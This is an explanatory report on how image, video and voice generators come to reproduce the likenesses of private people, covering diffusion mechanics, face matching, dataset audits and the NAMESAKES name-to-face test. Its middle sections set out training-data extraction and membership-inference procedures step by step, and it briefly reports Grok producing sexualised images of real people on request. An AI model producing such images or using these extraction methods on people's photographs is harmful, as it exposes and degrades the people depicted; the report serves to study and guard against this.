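# How generative models should handle the likenesses of identifiable private individuals

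## Whose likeness is at stake, and how a model comes to produce it

Image, video and voice generators turn a request, usually a sentence or two of text, into a new picture, clip or recording. Some of their output shows real people, and most real people are not famous. Suppose a payroll clerk's photograph appears in the staff newsletter. A man in her department gives it to an image generator and asks for a picture of her slumped at her desk beside an empty vodka bottle. She has never drunk at work, but he posts the result in the department's chat.

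Most of what is wrong here is the harm to her. Colleagues may believe the picture, her manager may act on it, and she has to keep denying something that never happened. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that the man has wronged her even if nobody else ever sees the picture, because she had the right to decide who may use her face to stage things she never did. Kirkpatrick compares him to a creditor who steals his debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 she owes him. The sum is correct, but the creditor has still wronged her by signing in her place.

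The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick discusses, doubt that a person who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it secure and private does anything inherently wrong, and Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions reach a stalemate here. Kirkpatrick's own cases are also pornographic, and fewer people will object to a fake picture of someone with a vodka bottle that stays on one man's phone. But the dispute matters less for designing safeguards than it might seem, because the company that runs the generator sees the request and the picture, not whether the man later shares it in the department chat. The company's only sure chance to act is before it delivers the picture.

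### Likeness, identifiable, private

A *likeness* is a depiction from which someone could recognise a particular real person, usually by the face but sometimes by the voice or body. It need not copy a photograph or be true. The depiction of the clerk beside her bottle is a likeness even though the scene is fictional.

A person is *identifiable* in a depiction when someone can single her out, either from the depiction alone or from the depiction together with its context. A lot hangs on "someone". A stranger sees a woman at a desk; her department sees her. Put her surname in the caption, or post the picture where everyone knows who sits by that window, and it identifies her even with her face turned away. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied sexualised pictures that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced on request. The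 three researchers labelled a sample themselves and sometimes could not agree whether an image showed a real person at all, or whether the pictures before and after editing showed the same one. They were strangers to the people in the pictures. A sister would rarely hesitate. (The law has its own tests of recognisability, which need not coincide with this one.)

A *private individual* is a person with no public role, whose face is not widely known. This definition is hard to apply because a public role is not visible in a picture, and often only a web search would settle it. In the Grok study, two annotators sorted the targets by public role and reached an agreement of 0.441 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is full agreement. On perceived gender they reached 0.913. On public role, they disagreed most often over whether somebody was a private individual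 or a content creator. The AI model that labelled the whole collection gave the right role only 52% of the time.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the anonymous forum 4chan, set the threshold for influencers at 10,000 followers on one platform. This makes counting possible, but it would classify a baker with 11,000 followers as a celebrity even if most people in her own town could not recognize her. The sensible default for a safeguard is to treat a face as private unless there is positive evidence that the person is a public figure.

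### Why private people are a different problem

Private people look rare in older research on misused likenesses, partly because some of it covered a marketplace that accepted only celebrity targets. Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues found on one 4chan board in early 2026, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier studies. Their classifier was right on only 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could be somewhat under half. In the Grok study, private individuals made up 22.7% of targets, but that figure is even less certain because the model that sorted people by role did so poorly. Even at the low end of what these errors allow, safeguards built around famous names would miss many people.

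An image generator learns to link a name to a face only from many captioned photographs, and famous people have thousands of these on the web. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tested early versions of Stable Diffusion on celebrities and politicians and estimated that the model needed between 234 and 527 training images of a person to imitate their likeness. Few private individuals have that many, so typing a private person's name into a generator will usually produce someone else's face.

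Her face also has no market value, so the right of publicity protects her less than it protects a celebrity. In the United States this right lets people control the commercial use of their name and face, but as Kirkpatrick notes, courts usually apply it to celebrities and to advertising. In the leading Supreme Court case, a broadcaster wanted to televise a performer's "human cannonball" act without his permission. The Court reasoned in part that performers need an economic incentive to invest in such an act, which does little to support a claim by the clerk.

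A private person also has no lawyers or publicists looking out for her, as a film star does, and no journalists who will report the fake. Cui and colleagues found material about a single celebrity in 38 threads, but material about private people rarely left the thread where it first appeared, so the person in it may never learn that it exists.

A false picture of the clerk reaches only forty people, but they are the ones who matter in her life, including her manager and the man at the next desk, whereas one of an actress reaches millions who have never met her and can compare it with many other pictures of her. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which revealed social rupture and isolation as well as immediate distress.

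### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Many current generators are *diffusion models*. Their developers start with an enormous collection of captioned pictures; LAION-5B, from which Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned, holds 5.85 billion pairs from the web. The training procedure takes one picture $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of *Reusing Computation in Text-to-Image Diffusion for Efficient Generation of Image Sets* (2025),

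$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon .$$

The picture is clean when $\alpha(t)$ is 1 and pure noise when it is 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the value of $t$ and the caption, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers, and estimates the noise. The procedure compares this estimate with the noise it added, adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference, and repeats this with another picture.

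To generate a picture, the program runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a picture remains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the network receives the prompt at every step, and that the same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

During training, the network retains whatever helps it predict the noise, which is mostly general knowledge, such as what desks look like. The procedure isn't designed to store photographs. But if one photograph appeared in the training data hundreds of times, reproducing it may be the easiest way to predict the noise well. And if thousands of pictures of one face were captioned with the same name, the network will learn to associate that name with that face.

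Diffusion models are one of several families of image generators. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) also describes generators that build an image one small piece after another. These also learn from captioned pictures, and a likeness can get into their output in the same ways.

### How a face matcher compares two faces

To find out whether a generated face is somebody's, engineers use a face matcher. It locates the face, straightens it, and passes it through a network that turns it into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers (often several hundred) computed so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. The usual score for comparing two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their *cosine similarity*:

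$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. With lists of two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.

Similarity scores are lower in practice than newcomers expect. Verma and colleagues compared real photographs of celebrities with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from their names. The best-imitated celebrities averaged about 0.5, and those with few training photographs scored near 0. Fifteen people rated 100 of the generated pictures for resemblance, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores. Because the faces were celebrities', this is weak evidence of how well the scores would match a colleague's judgment of a face she sees every day.

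Somebody also has to choose the score above which two faces count as the same person. Whatever the threshold, some pairs of different people will score above it, and the share that do is the *false match rate*.

### Four routes to a likeness

**Recall from training.** A model can reproduce a training picture almost exactly (*image memorisation*) or produce a person's face in new scenes without copying any one picture (*identity memorisation*). Identity memorisation mostly affects famous people. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on more than a thousand public figures and found that the better known a person was, the closer the generated face came to the real one. When given an unfamiliar name, the models made up a face based on what the name suggested about sex or origin. Such a face is not a likeness of the person named, though captioning it with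 the name may still point people to that person.

An image model can memorise a photograph of anyone, because memorisation depends heavily on how often a picture recurs in the training data. A private person whose photograph became a meme copied across thousands of web pages is at risk of having it memorised. Researchers look for memorised images by *extraction*, which means generating images in bulk and checking them against the training set.

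**A supplied photo.** Many generators accept a *reference image*, a photograph that the user provides for the model to copy from or edit. This is a small extension of the mechanism above. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) notes that the denoising network can take a text prompt, a reference image or both. The model doesn't need to have learned the clerk's face in training, because it can copy it from the newsletter photograph. On X, Grok can work from a picture already in the thread, so the user doesn't have to upload one.

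This is probably the main route for private people. Cui and colleagues report that a single photograph is now enough for both still pictures and short videos.

**Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on a small set of pictures of one person. According to earlier work that Cui and colleagues cite, about 20 clear photographs are enough. The common technique leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small file of extra weights that plugs into it. With this file, the model can depict that person in any scene without a photograph attached to the request, and the file's maker can share it with others. Ready-made files mostly depict celebrities. The openly available model SDXL made 36.4% of the celebrity images in the 4chan collection and 18.2% of the others, a difference Cui and colleagues attribute to the supply of celebrity files.

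**Chance.** A *chance resemblance* is a generated face that looks like a real person although nothing about that person went into it. Such resemblances are far more common than most people would expect, at least as measured by a face matcher. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) searched collections of real photographs for the nearest matches to faces from nine published synthetic sets. Against two of the collections, containing about 10,600 and 206,000 people, at least 99.9% of the synthetic faces in every set matched a real person, even when the generator had not been trained on that collection. The explanation is that real people in a large crowd also have near-doubles, who often resembled them more closely than the synthetic faces did.

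In one of the nine sets, however, five of the 55 images filed under each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photographs. A match alone is not enough to tell copying from coincidence. A company that refused every face with a match somewhere would refuse nearly everything, and most of those refusals would be *over-refusals*, meaning refusals of requests that its own policy allows.

The routes differ in who is in a position to know that a real person is involved.

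| Route | Does the user know? | Does the company know? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Yes, if the request names the person; otherwise usually not | Only if it has tested the model for this |
| Supplied photo | Usually yes | It holds the photo, but not her identity or her consent |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever trained the model does; later users may not | Perhaps, if it ran the training; hardly, if someone trained the model elsewhere |
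| Chance | No | No |

### The harms, and which of them reach private people

*Digital Replicas, Part I*, from the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, sorts the harms of digital doubles into commercial, dignitary and democratic. These categories fit celebrities and politicians best. Commercial harm covers losing control over the sale of one's name and face, and losing work to a replica. It occasionally affects private people, such as when an advertiser uses an unknown person's face. Democratic harm, such as a forged speech before an election, rarely involves their likenesses. Nearly all cases involving private people fall under dignitary harm.

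The literature that Kirkpatrick reviews divides this broad category further. Fakes are used to blackmail and intimidate people and to attribute to them things they never said. They damage reputations and cause lasting distress. All of this can happen to the clerk. She can also suffer *epistemic* harm, the loss of pictures as evidence, which writers usually discuss at the scale of whole democracies. In an office, it means that she cannot easily prove the vodka picture is fake, and that the man who made it can dismiss a real photograph of his own misconduct as generated.

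Newer taxonomies start from reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws on 499 of them and distinguishes between failures in building a system, failures in releasing it, and what people later do with its output. The scheme is general, but it fits the routes by which a model produces a likeness well. A training photograph that the model reproduces is a development failure, while an edited newsletter picture is misuse by a user.

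*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, nearly all of whom are private individuals by any definition. One category covers the harmful use of a minor's likeness, name or personal traits without consent, and includes 316 cases of sexualisation. Leaks of children's private images form a separate category. This separation is useful for adults too, because a recalled photograph can expose something true about a person, while an edited one usually shows something false. These counts depend on what newspapers and victims report, and private people's cases go unreported more often than most, for the reasons Cui and colleagues give.

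Chance resemblance doesn't fit these schemes well. The model used no images of the clerk or information about her to make the picture, so on Kirkpatrick's account nobody used her face without permission. But if the picture shows a drunk woman at an office desk and people in her department think it is her, she has to deny it just as she would if someone had used her likeness deliberately.

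## Testing for training photographs the model can reproduce

A developer can test whether a model reproduces its training photographs before anyone makes a request. There is little to test that early for the other three routes, because each depends on something that comes later, such as a supplied photo, a fine-tuned file or a prompt that happens to produce someone's likeness. A model can recall only pictures it was trained on, so the test begins by checking whether the training set contains photographs of private people.

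### Private people in the training data

They are there in large numbers. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. The collection's curators publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures with a script. In April 2025 the auditors ran it on a random 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the collection. They used software to read the text in the pictures and search it and the captions for names, document types and number patterns. Much of what the software flagged was a false alarm, so the auditors looked at the flagged pictures themselves and counted only what they could confirm.

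The auditors found passports, driving licences, credit cards with the security code showing, and résumés. Among 3,634 candidate pictures, 805 were legible résumés that did not look fake. For 168 of these, the auditors found a LinkedIn profile or another web page that matched the person on at least three details. At that rate, the whole collection would contain between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people. The real number is higher, because the auditors worked mainly in English and could not confirm anyone without a public profile.

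CommonPool's curators tried to protect people with a script that blurs every face their detection program marked. To see how many faces the program had missed, the auditors ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random pictures. It marked faces in 1,445 pictures where the curators' program had marked none, and the auditors saw a real human face in 854 of those. Scaled to the whole collection, that is between 100 and 119 million pictures. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, so a stranger would struggle to identify anyone from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Developers can also switch the blurring off. The curators' program marked a face in about a quarter of the 100,000 pictures, so a developer who did this would get roughly three billion pictures with unblurred faces.

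The most troubling items show children. One picture shows a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gives the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs, and the parents may well have consented to their publication there.

Nobody outside the companies knows which commercial generators were trained on CommonPool. But its curators acknowledge a substantial overlap with LAION-5B, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of that dataset. LAION-5B's publishers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Hong and colleagues also report that someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's developers replied that the website hosting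 the pictures was responsible. Deleting a picture from its website stops later downloads, and by April 2025 about 21% of the sampled CommonPool links had failed for various reasons. But deletion doesn't affect copies that developers already hold or models already trained on them.

### Why a model memorises some pictures and not others

Very few of these billions of pictures are ones that a model can reproduce. The noising equation in the previous section helps to explain which. Estimating the noise in a picture amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. A network that pushed its training error as low as it could go would, for a noisy picture $x_t$ with caption $c$, estimate

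$$\hat{x}(x_t,c)=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_i\|^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t))}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the training pictures with that caption and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In words, the estimate is an average of the matching training pictures, and those closest to the noisy picture count most.

A network that reached this minimum could only reproduce training pictures. Real networks stay well above it because they have to fit hundreds of millions of pictures with a limited number of weights, but they come close to it for some pictures.

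Duplication is the best-documented reason a model can reproduce a training photograph, since a picture that occurs 300 times in the data counts 300 times in the training loss. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion, most of which had at least 100 near-copies among its 160 million training pictures. This result somewhat overstates the role of duplicates, because the researchers searched among heavily duplicated pictures.

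An unusual caption has a similar effect. If thousands of pictures share the caption "woman at a desk", the network has to average over all of them. If a caption contains a rare surname and belongs to one picture, the network has only one picture to average, so its best estimate is that picture whatever the noise looks like. Sharma and Martiniani's *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Somepalli and colleagues as finding that captions matter about as much as duplicates, and that models trained without captions copy much less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on findings that particular "trigger" words in a prompt make a model reproduce a training picture. A private person's name could well be such a word, since it may occur nowhere else in the data.

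How long a model can be trained before it memorises pictures depends on the size of the training set. Sharma and Martiniani also summarise experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that a diffusion model starts to produce good pictures after a roughly constant amount of training, however many pictures it learns from. Memorisation starts later, after an amount of training that grows in proportion to the number of pictures, so a developer with twice as many pictures can train for about twice as long before it begins. The risk is therefore greater for people in small sets, such as a few thousand staff portraits, than for people in web-scale sets.

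Larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues trained small models of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a research set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and tried to tell from each model's errors which pictures it had trained on. Allowing 5% false alarms, they identified 17.3% of the training pictures for the smallest model and 42.6% for the largest, though the rate did not rise steadily with size.

### The extraction procedure and its first result

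Carlini and colleagues also developed the procedure that most later extraction studies adapt or use as a point of comparison. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 as follows.

1. **Choose prompts.** The researchers wanted captions of heavily duplicated pictures. Comparing 160 million pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used a network called CLIP to turn each picture into 512 numbers and looked for pairs with high cosine similarity. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures.
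2. **Generate many images for each prompt.** They made 500 per caption, each from different starting noise, which came to 175 million images.
3. **Look for near-identical clusters.** Different noise normally gives different pictures, so a model that keeps returning the same one has probably memorised it. The program compared all 500 images for a prompt with each other and flagged the prompt if at least 10 of them all nearly matched one another. Images that merely shared a grey background caused false alarms, so it cut each image into 16 tiles and judged a pair by its worst-matching tile.
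4. **Confirm against the training set.** Only now did the researchers look at the original pictures. They accepted a match when the distance
$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$
was at most 0.15, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Identical pictures score 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02.

The test found 94 matches. Checking the thousand most suspicious images by eye added 13 near-copies that the threshold had missed, for a total of 107 (later papers give 109). That is one in 1.5 million training pictures, and the test generated 1.6 million images for each one recovered. Of the 350,000 captions tried, about one in 3,300 led the model to reproduce its picture.

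In 58% of the recovered pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person. The best-known example is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, a public figure, which the model reproduces almost unchanged when prompted with her name. The 58% figure does not separate public figures from private people, and the researchers published only pictures of public figures to avoid exposing anyone. The result therefore shows that models can memorise portraits, but most of the published evidence concerns public figures.

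They then tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. They considered this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is loose because their Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list, to pictures with fewer copies. Their other comparison, discussed below with single photographs, is firmer and matters more for private people.

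### What later tests recovered

The 2023 procedure needs captions from the training set. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, instead wrote prompts using the vocabulary of online shops. Print-on-demand sites place thousands of designs on the same stock photograph, so the same person appears in the same pose wearing many different T-shirts. Deduplication software often misses these pictures because the designs differ. The researchers collected 108 product phrases, put words such as "Galaxy" or "Floral" in front of them, and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 67 memorised templates, meaning pictures that recur with one part changed.

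Some of the templates contain real people. The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" returned the face of a person whom the researchers traced to a listing on the shop Redbubble and could identify by name. The prompt mentions no person, so a user would assume the face was invented. Catalogue models agreed to be photographed to sell shirts, but most have no public role and few strangers would recognize them. Reproduced images of these models are the closest this literature comes to direct evidence about private individuals.

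The yield of one template per 170 images is much higher than one picture per 1.6 million, but the two figures count different things, because a template can be a living room or a beach towel. The researchers judged many of the matches by eye, and a separate study with 70 participants supported their judgments. The effect was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, but still present. In some cases the models no longer reproduced the full picture but kept the pose, and in others they generated a person with the tattoo from one photograph and the hair from another.

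Yarkoni and colleagues also searched two logs of real users' prompts for their product phrases and tried 35 of the shortest prompts they found. Fifteen (43%) reproduced a known template, which shows that people come across these phrases without trying. The rate for ordinary requests can't be taken from this figure, because the phrases occur in well under 1% of the logged prompts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, extracted training images from models trained without captions, which had been thought safer. They generated a batch of images, sorted them into clusters of similar ones, and trained a small add-on that, in place of captions, steers the model towards a chosen cluster. Their tests on faces used CelebA, a research set of celebrity photographs, so the results are evidence about how models memorise portraits, but not about who is at risk. On a 25,000-picture version of the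 set, 1.84% of generated images closely resembled a training picture (a score between 0.5 and 0.6 on a copy-detection network). On the full set, with the same number of passes through the data, 0.27% did. Near-exact copies were rarer, at 0.03% and 0.02%, and on the full set that amounts to about one image out of 5,120. With a version of Stable Diffusion, checked against pictures that other researchers already knew to be memorised, the method recovered about 30 distinct ones from 512,000 images.

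Sharma and Martiniani used neither captions nor add-ons. They took an image, added noise until little of it was left, let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove the noise, and repeated this 10,000 times. The image changed at first, then sometimes stayed on one picture for thousands of rounds. A reverse image search showed that many of these pictures were from the web. The examples they show are logos, product photographs and furnished rooms, which fits the idea that a model without a name to guide it produces the images repeated most often on the web.

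Autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, reproduced more training pictures. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested three families trained on ImageNet, a research set of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. They measured how well each model predicted the pieces of every training picture and kept the 5,000 best-predicted pictures. They then gave the model only the first pieces of each one and had it complete the rest. The largest model of one family, VAR, completed 698 pictures almost exactly, about one in 1,800 of its training set. The largest models of the other two families completed 36 and 5, and the smaller models of all three families completed none.

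The test doesn't reveal a face the tester couldn't already see, because the tester has the picture and gives the model part of it. These numbers are therefore less alarming for a private person than they seem. The test does show that the model stores the photograph in some form, and that larger models store more.

Findings on video models conflict. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several open models with 500 prompts chosen as likely to trigger copying, and recovered training clips from every text-driven model it tried. The models also reproduced still pictures, because many video models start from an image model and inherit what it memorised. *VMDT* (2025), a broad test of video models, found little copying, with an average similarity to the training clip of about 0.24, against roughly 0.7 for image models. Part of the gap probably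 comes from VMDT's prompts, which were all of a uniform length and which its developers concede may have missed some memorisation.

Another part may come from what each test compares. According to *VidLeaks* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training videos, models tend to keep a few distinctive frames rather than whole clips, so comparing all frames dilutes the match. Chen and colleagues score a clip by its best-matching frame, which agreed better with human judgment than comparing entire clips. This is also the right rule for a likeness, since one frame is enough to recognise someone. Chen and colleagues measured copied movement separately, because a person's walk can identify them even when the face has changed.

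### A photograph that appears once

If the clerk's newsletter photograph appears in only one place on the web and a crawler collected it, the most relevant experiment is one Carlini and colleagues ran on pictures without duplicates. They reasoned that a model would be most likely to memorise unusual pictures, so they ranked pictures by how far each lay from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's numerical representation of images. They tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion and got none. They tried 500 from Imagen and got three, none of which had a duplicate in the training set.

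A staff portrait is an ordinary picture, so her risk is presumably lower than that of these outliers. A general-purpose generator with web-scale training data is very unlikely to produce a near-exact copy of a photograph that occurs once, and a company worried about private people's faces should put more of its effort into supplied photos. But zero out of 10,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would be 48,000 photographs out of 160 million.

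The judgment also depends on the model. If a hospital trains its own generator on a few thousand patient photographs, the captions may name individuals, and training may run long enough to reach the memorisation stage. With so small a set, the model may well be able to reproduce a photograph that appears only once.

It is also hard to establish that a photograph appears only once, and people don't usually know how many copies of their picture exist. Of the 168 traceable résumés in the CommonPool sample, 20 had duplicates on other image-hosting sites. Hong and colleagues traced one military document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in the person's own name, and found the same image on a second site.

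### Why the measured rate is a lower bound

The figure of one picture in 1.5 million counts only the matches the procedure could find. The researchers tried the captions of 350,000 of the 160 million pictures, about 0.2%. These were the most likely to produce a match, so multiplying the result by 500 would overstate the total, but some of the other 99.8% could surely have produced a match too.

The cluster rule hides more. A prompt counts only if at least 10 of 500 images agree, so the model has to return the photograph about 2% of the time. Suppose it returns one portrait once in every thousand attempts. The chance that it appears at all among 500 images is

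$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 39\%,$$

and the chance of ten copies is practically nil. The test would report nothing. Yet if users of a popular service sent that prompt a million times, about a thousand of them would receive her portrait. Yarkoni and colleagues did in fact identify copies that came up fewer than ten times, and some that came up only once.

Pixel distance misses some copies too. An image that copies a woman's face but changes the background can fall outside the 0.15 threshold, even though her colleagues would recognise her at once. The definition also leaves out identity memorisation, which needs a separate test.

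A model may hold traces of a training picture even when testers cannot extract it. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular picture was in the training set, without trying to recover it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues extracted about 2.5% of the training pictures but could identify around 70% of the training set as such, with 1% false alarms. Kowalczuk and colleagues identified 94.6% for the largest VAR model, compared with 6.4% for the most exposed diffusion model they tested. If a training set has a sensitive theme, such as patients at one clinic, membership alone reveals private information about the people pictured.

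### What an outsider can test on a closed model

Most of these tests need more than the ability to enter text prompts. The table lists what each test requires and whether someone with only the public version of a commercial generator could run it.

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated images from one caption (Carlini and colleagues) | Training captions, hundreds of images per prompt, and the training set for the final check | Partly, with guessed captions and a web search in place of the final check |
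| Product phrases (Yarkoni and colleagues) | Short phrases and a reverse image search | Yes; they ran a small version on Midjourney |
| Repeated noising (Sharma and Martiniani) | Control over how much noise goes in and where the denoising starts | Usually not |
| Completing a picture from its first part (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | The original picture and the model's prediction for each piece | No |
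| Steering by clusters (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | The model's weights, in the main version | No |

The clerk, or a regulator acting for her, could guess the caption of her photograph. Good guesses are the newsletter's headline, the picture's file name, or her name with her employer's. She could use each guess as a prompt a few hundred times and compare the results with the original. If her portrait comes back, that is strong evidence that the model memorised it. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because she may have guessed the wrong caption, and the service may rewrite prompts or block some results before she sees them.

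The developer can run a far better test at modest cost. It can search its training set for near-copies of her photograph, count them, find their captions, and generate several thousand images from each caption. If it keeps the cluster rule, lowering the threshold from ten copies to two would catch reproductions that occur less often, but would also produce more false alarms for someone to check. Because it has the original, the developer can also drop the rule and compare every generated image directly with her photograph.

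## Testing whether a name brings up the right face

A generator that never returns the clerk's newsletter photograph may still be able to draw her face in new pictures. This is identity memorisation, and the tests in the previous section miss it because they detect copies. To find it, a tester enters a person's name and checks whether the generated face is theirs. For most private people, the model will generate an invented face, which can also cause harm.

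### How a name comes to stand for a face

A name that occurs in only one caption tends to make the network reproduce that photograph. If five hundred different photographs carry the same name, reproducing any one of them would match the others poorly. They all show the same face, so the network reduces its error most by linking the name to the face and taking the clothes and the room from the rest of the prompt.

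The experiments in *MagicNaming* (2024) support this account. Altering or moving the part of the encoded prompt that represents a celebrity's name left the rest of the scene intact. The researchers then trained an encoder that turns a photograph of any person into a substitute for a name, and adding this substitute to the prompt gave consistent pictures of that person. So the model could draw faces that no word in its training data led to, and the clerk is protected mostly because nothing links her name to her face.

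Verma and colleagues estimate that a model needs several hundred pictures of a celebrity or politician to link the name to the face, but the kind of picture matters too. Politicians needed fewer than celebrities, probably because about twice as many of their pictures showed them alone. Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities, appeared in 706 training pictures but was alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. If this holds for private people, someone who appears mostly in team photographs runs little risk of being imitated, while an estate agent who poses alone, with her name, in hundreds of advertisements runs more.

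A model can also generate the same face for similar names. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that spelling, but her generated face scored 0.26 for similarity to her real one, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 pictures under "Thandie Newton", a spelling that the text encoder represents almost identically. A model prompted with the name of a private person may therefore generate a celebrity's face if their names differ by one letter.

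### What the model draws for other names

When a model hasn't learned what a named person looks like, it generates a face from its associations with the name. Alper and colleagues showed this by generating several faces for unfamiliar names, such as Gertrude Schwartz and Mehmet Demir, and blending the faces for each name into one. The blended faces reflected the sex, race and age that people associate with the names.

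Where the name gives no hint, the model falls back on its defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Each model's pictures were strongly skewed toward a particular sex, race and skin tone, and the skew differed between the two models. Six of the eight models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) drew people aged 20 to 39 in more than 80% of their pictures, so if the clerk is 58, the picture under her name may well show a woman of 30. The problem persists in newer generators. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) scored stereotyping from 0 to 5 when the prompt left a person's traits open, and all four generators it tested, including GPT Image 2, averaged above 3.

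### The NAMESAKES test

Alper and colleagues wanted to tell remembered faces from invented ones without using a photograph of the person, the training data or the model's internals. Their dataset, NAMESAKES, starts from about 190,000 English Wikipedia pages about people and uses each page's view count as a measure of fame. They sampled evenly across the logarithm of the count to include both stars and obscure people, then kept the 1,269 people who had a freely licensed photograph in which software could find a face. Shakira's page had about 100,000 views, while pages for the least famous people had about ten.

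The researchers also gave each person an altered twin name. They replaced each part of the real name with the most similarly spelled name on Wikipedia that had the same first letter, so Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster. No twin matched any of the 190,000 names, so the models were unlikely to have learned a face for it.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL-Base), Flux1-Dev and a faster "distilled" version of each, SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell. They generated four images per name with the prompt "a picture of the person", followed by the name. A face matcher turned each face into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product $a \cdot b$.

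**Reference similarity** measures whether the name brings up the right face. It is the average similarity between the $k$ generated faces $e_1,\dots,e_k$ and a real photograph $e_{\text{gt}}$, which the generator never receives:

$$s_{\text{gt}}=\frac{e_1\cdot e_{\text{gt}}+\dots+e_k\cdot e_{\text{gt}}}{k}$$

The other two scores try to predict this one without the photograph. **Dispersion** measures how much the generated faces differ from one another, where $\bar e$ is the average of their embeddings:

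$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i-\bar e\|^2$$

If the model has a face for the name, it should draw roughly the same person each time, and $\delta$ will be low. Because every embedding has length 1, $\delta$ equals $1-\|\bar e\|^2$, which is easy to work out by hand. Suppose every two of the four faces have the same similarity $c$. Then $\|\bar e\|^2$ is the sum of 16 products divided by 16. Four of these multiply an embedding by itself and equal 1, and the other twelve equal $c$, so

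$$\delta = 1-\frac{4+12c}{16}=1-\frac{1+3c}{4}$$

Four pictures of what looks like one person, with $c=0.7$, have a dispersion of 0.225. For four different people, with $c=0.2$, it is 0.6. If the similarities vary, the formula still holds with $c$ as their average. On SDXL-Base the altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58, so faces generated from the same altered name had an average similarity of about 0.23. Dispersion also depends on the number of images, and with 20 images $c=0.2$ would give 0.76. Testers should therefore generate the same number of images for every name they compare.

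Low dispersion can mislead, because some models draw much the same face for every name they have no face for. **Centroid similarity** addresses this by comparing the average face for one name with the average faces for all the others and keeping the closest match:

$$s_{\text{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'}\ \hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

Here $\hat e$ is $\bar e$ scaled to length 1, and $\hat e'$ ranges over the same average for the other names. A generic face will closely match the average for some other name, but a remembered face should be distinctive, so a remembered name should score low on both measures.

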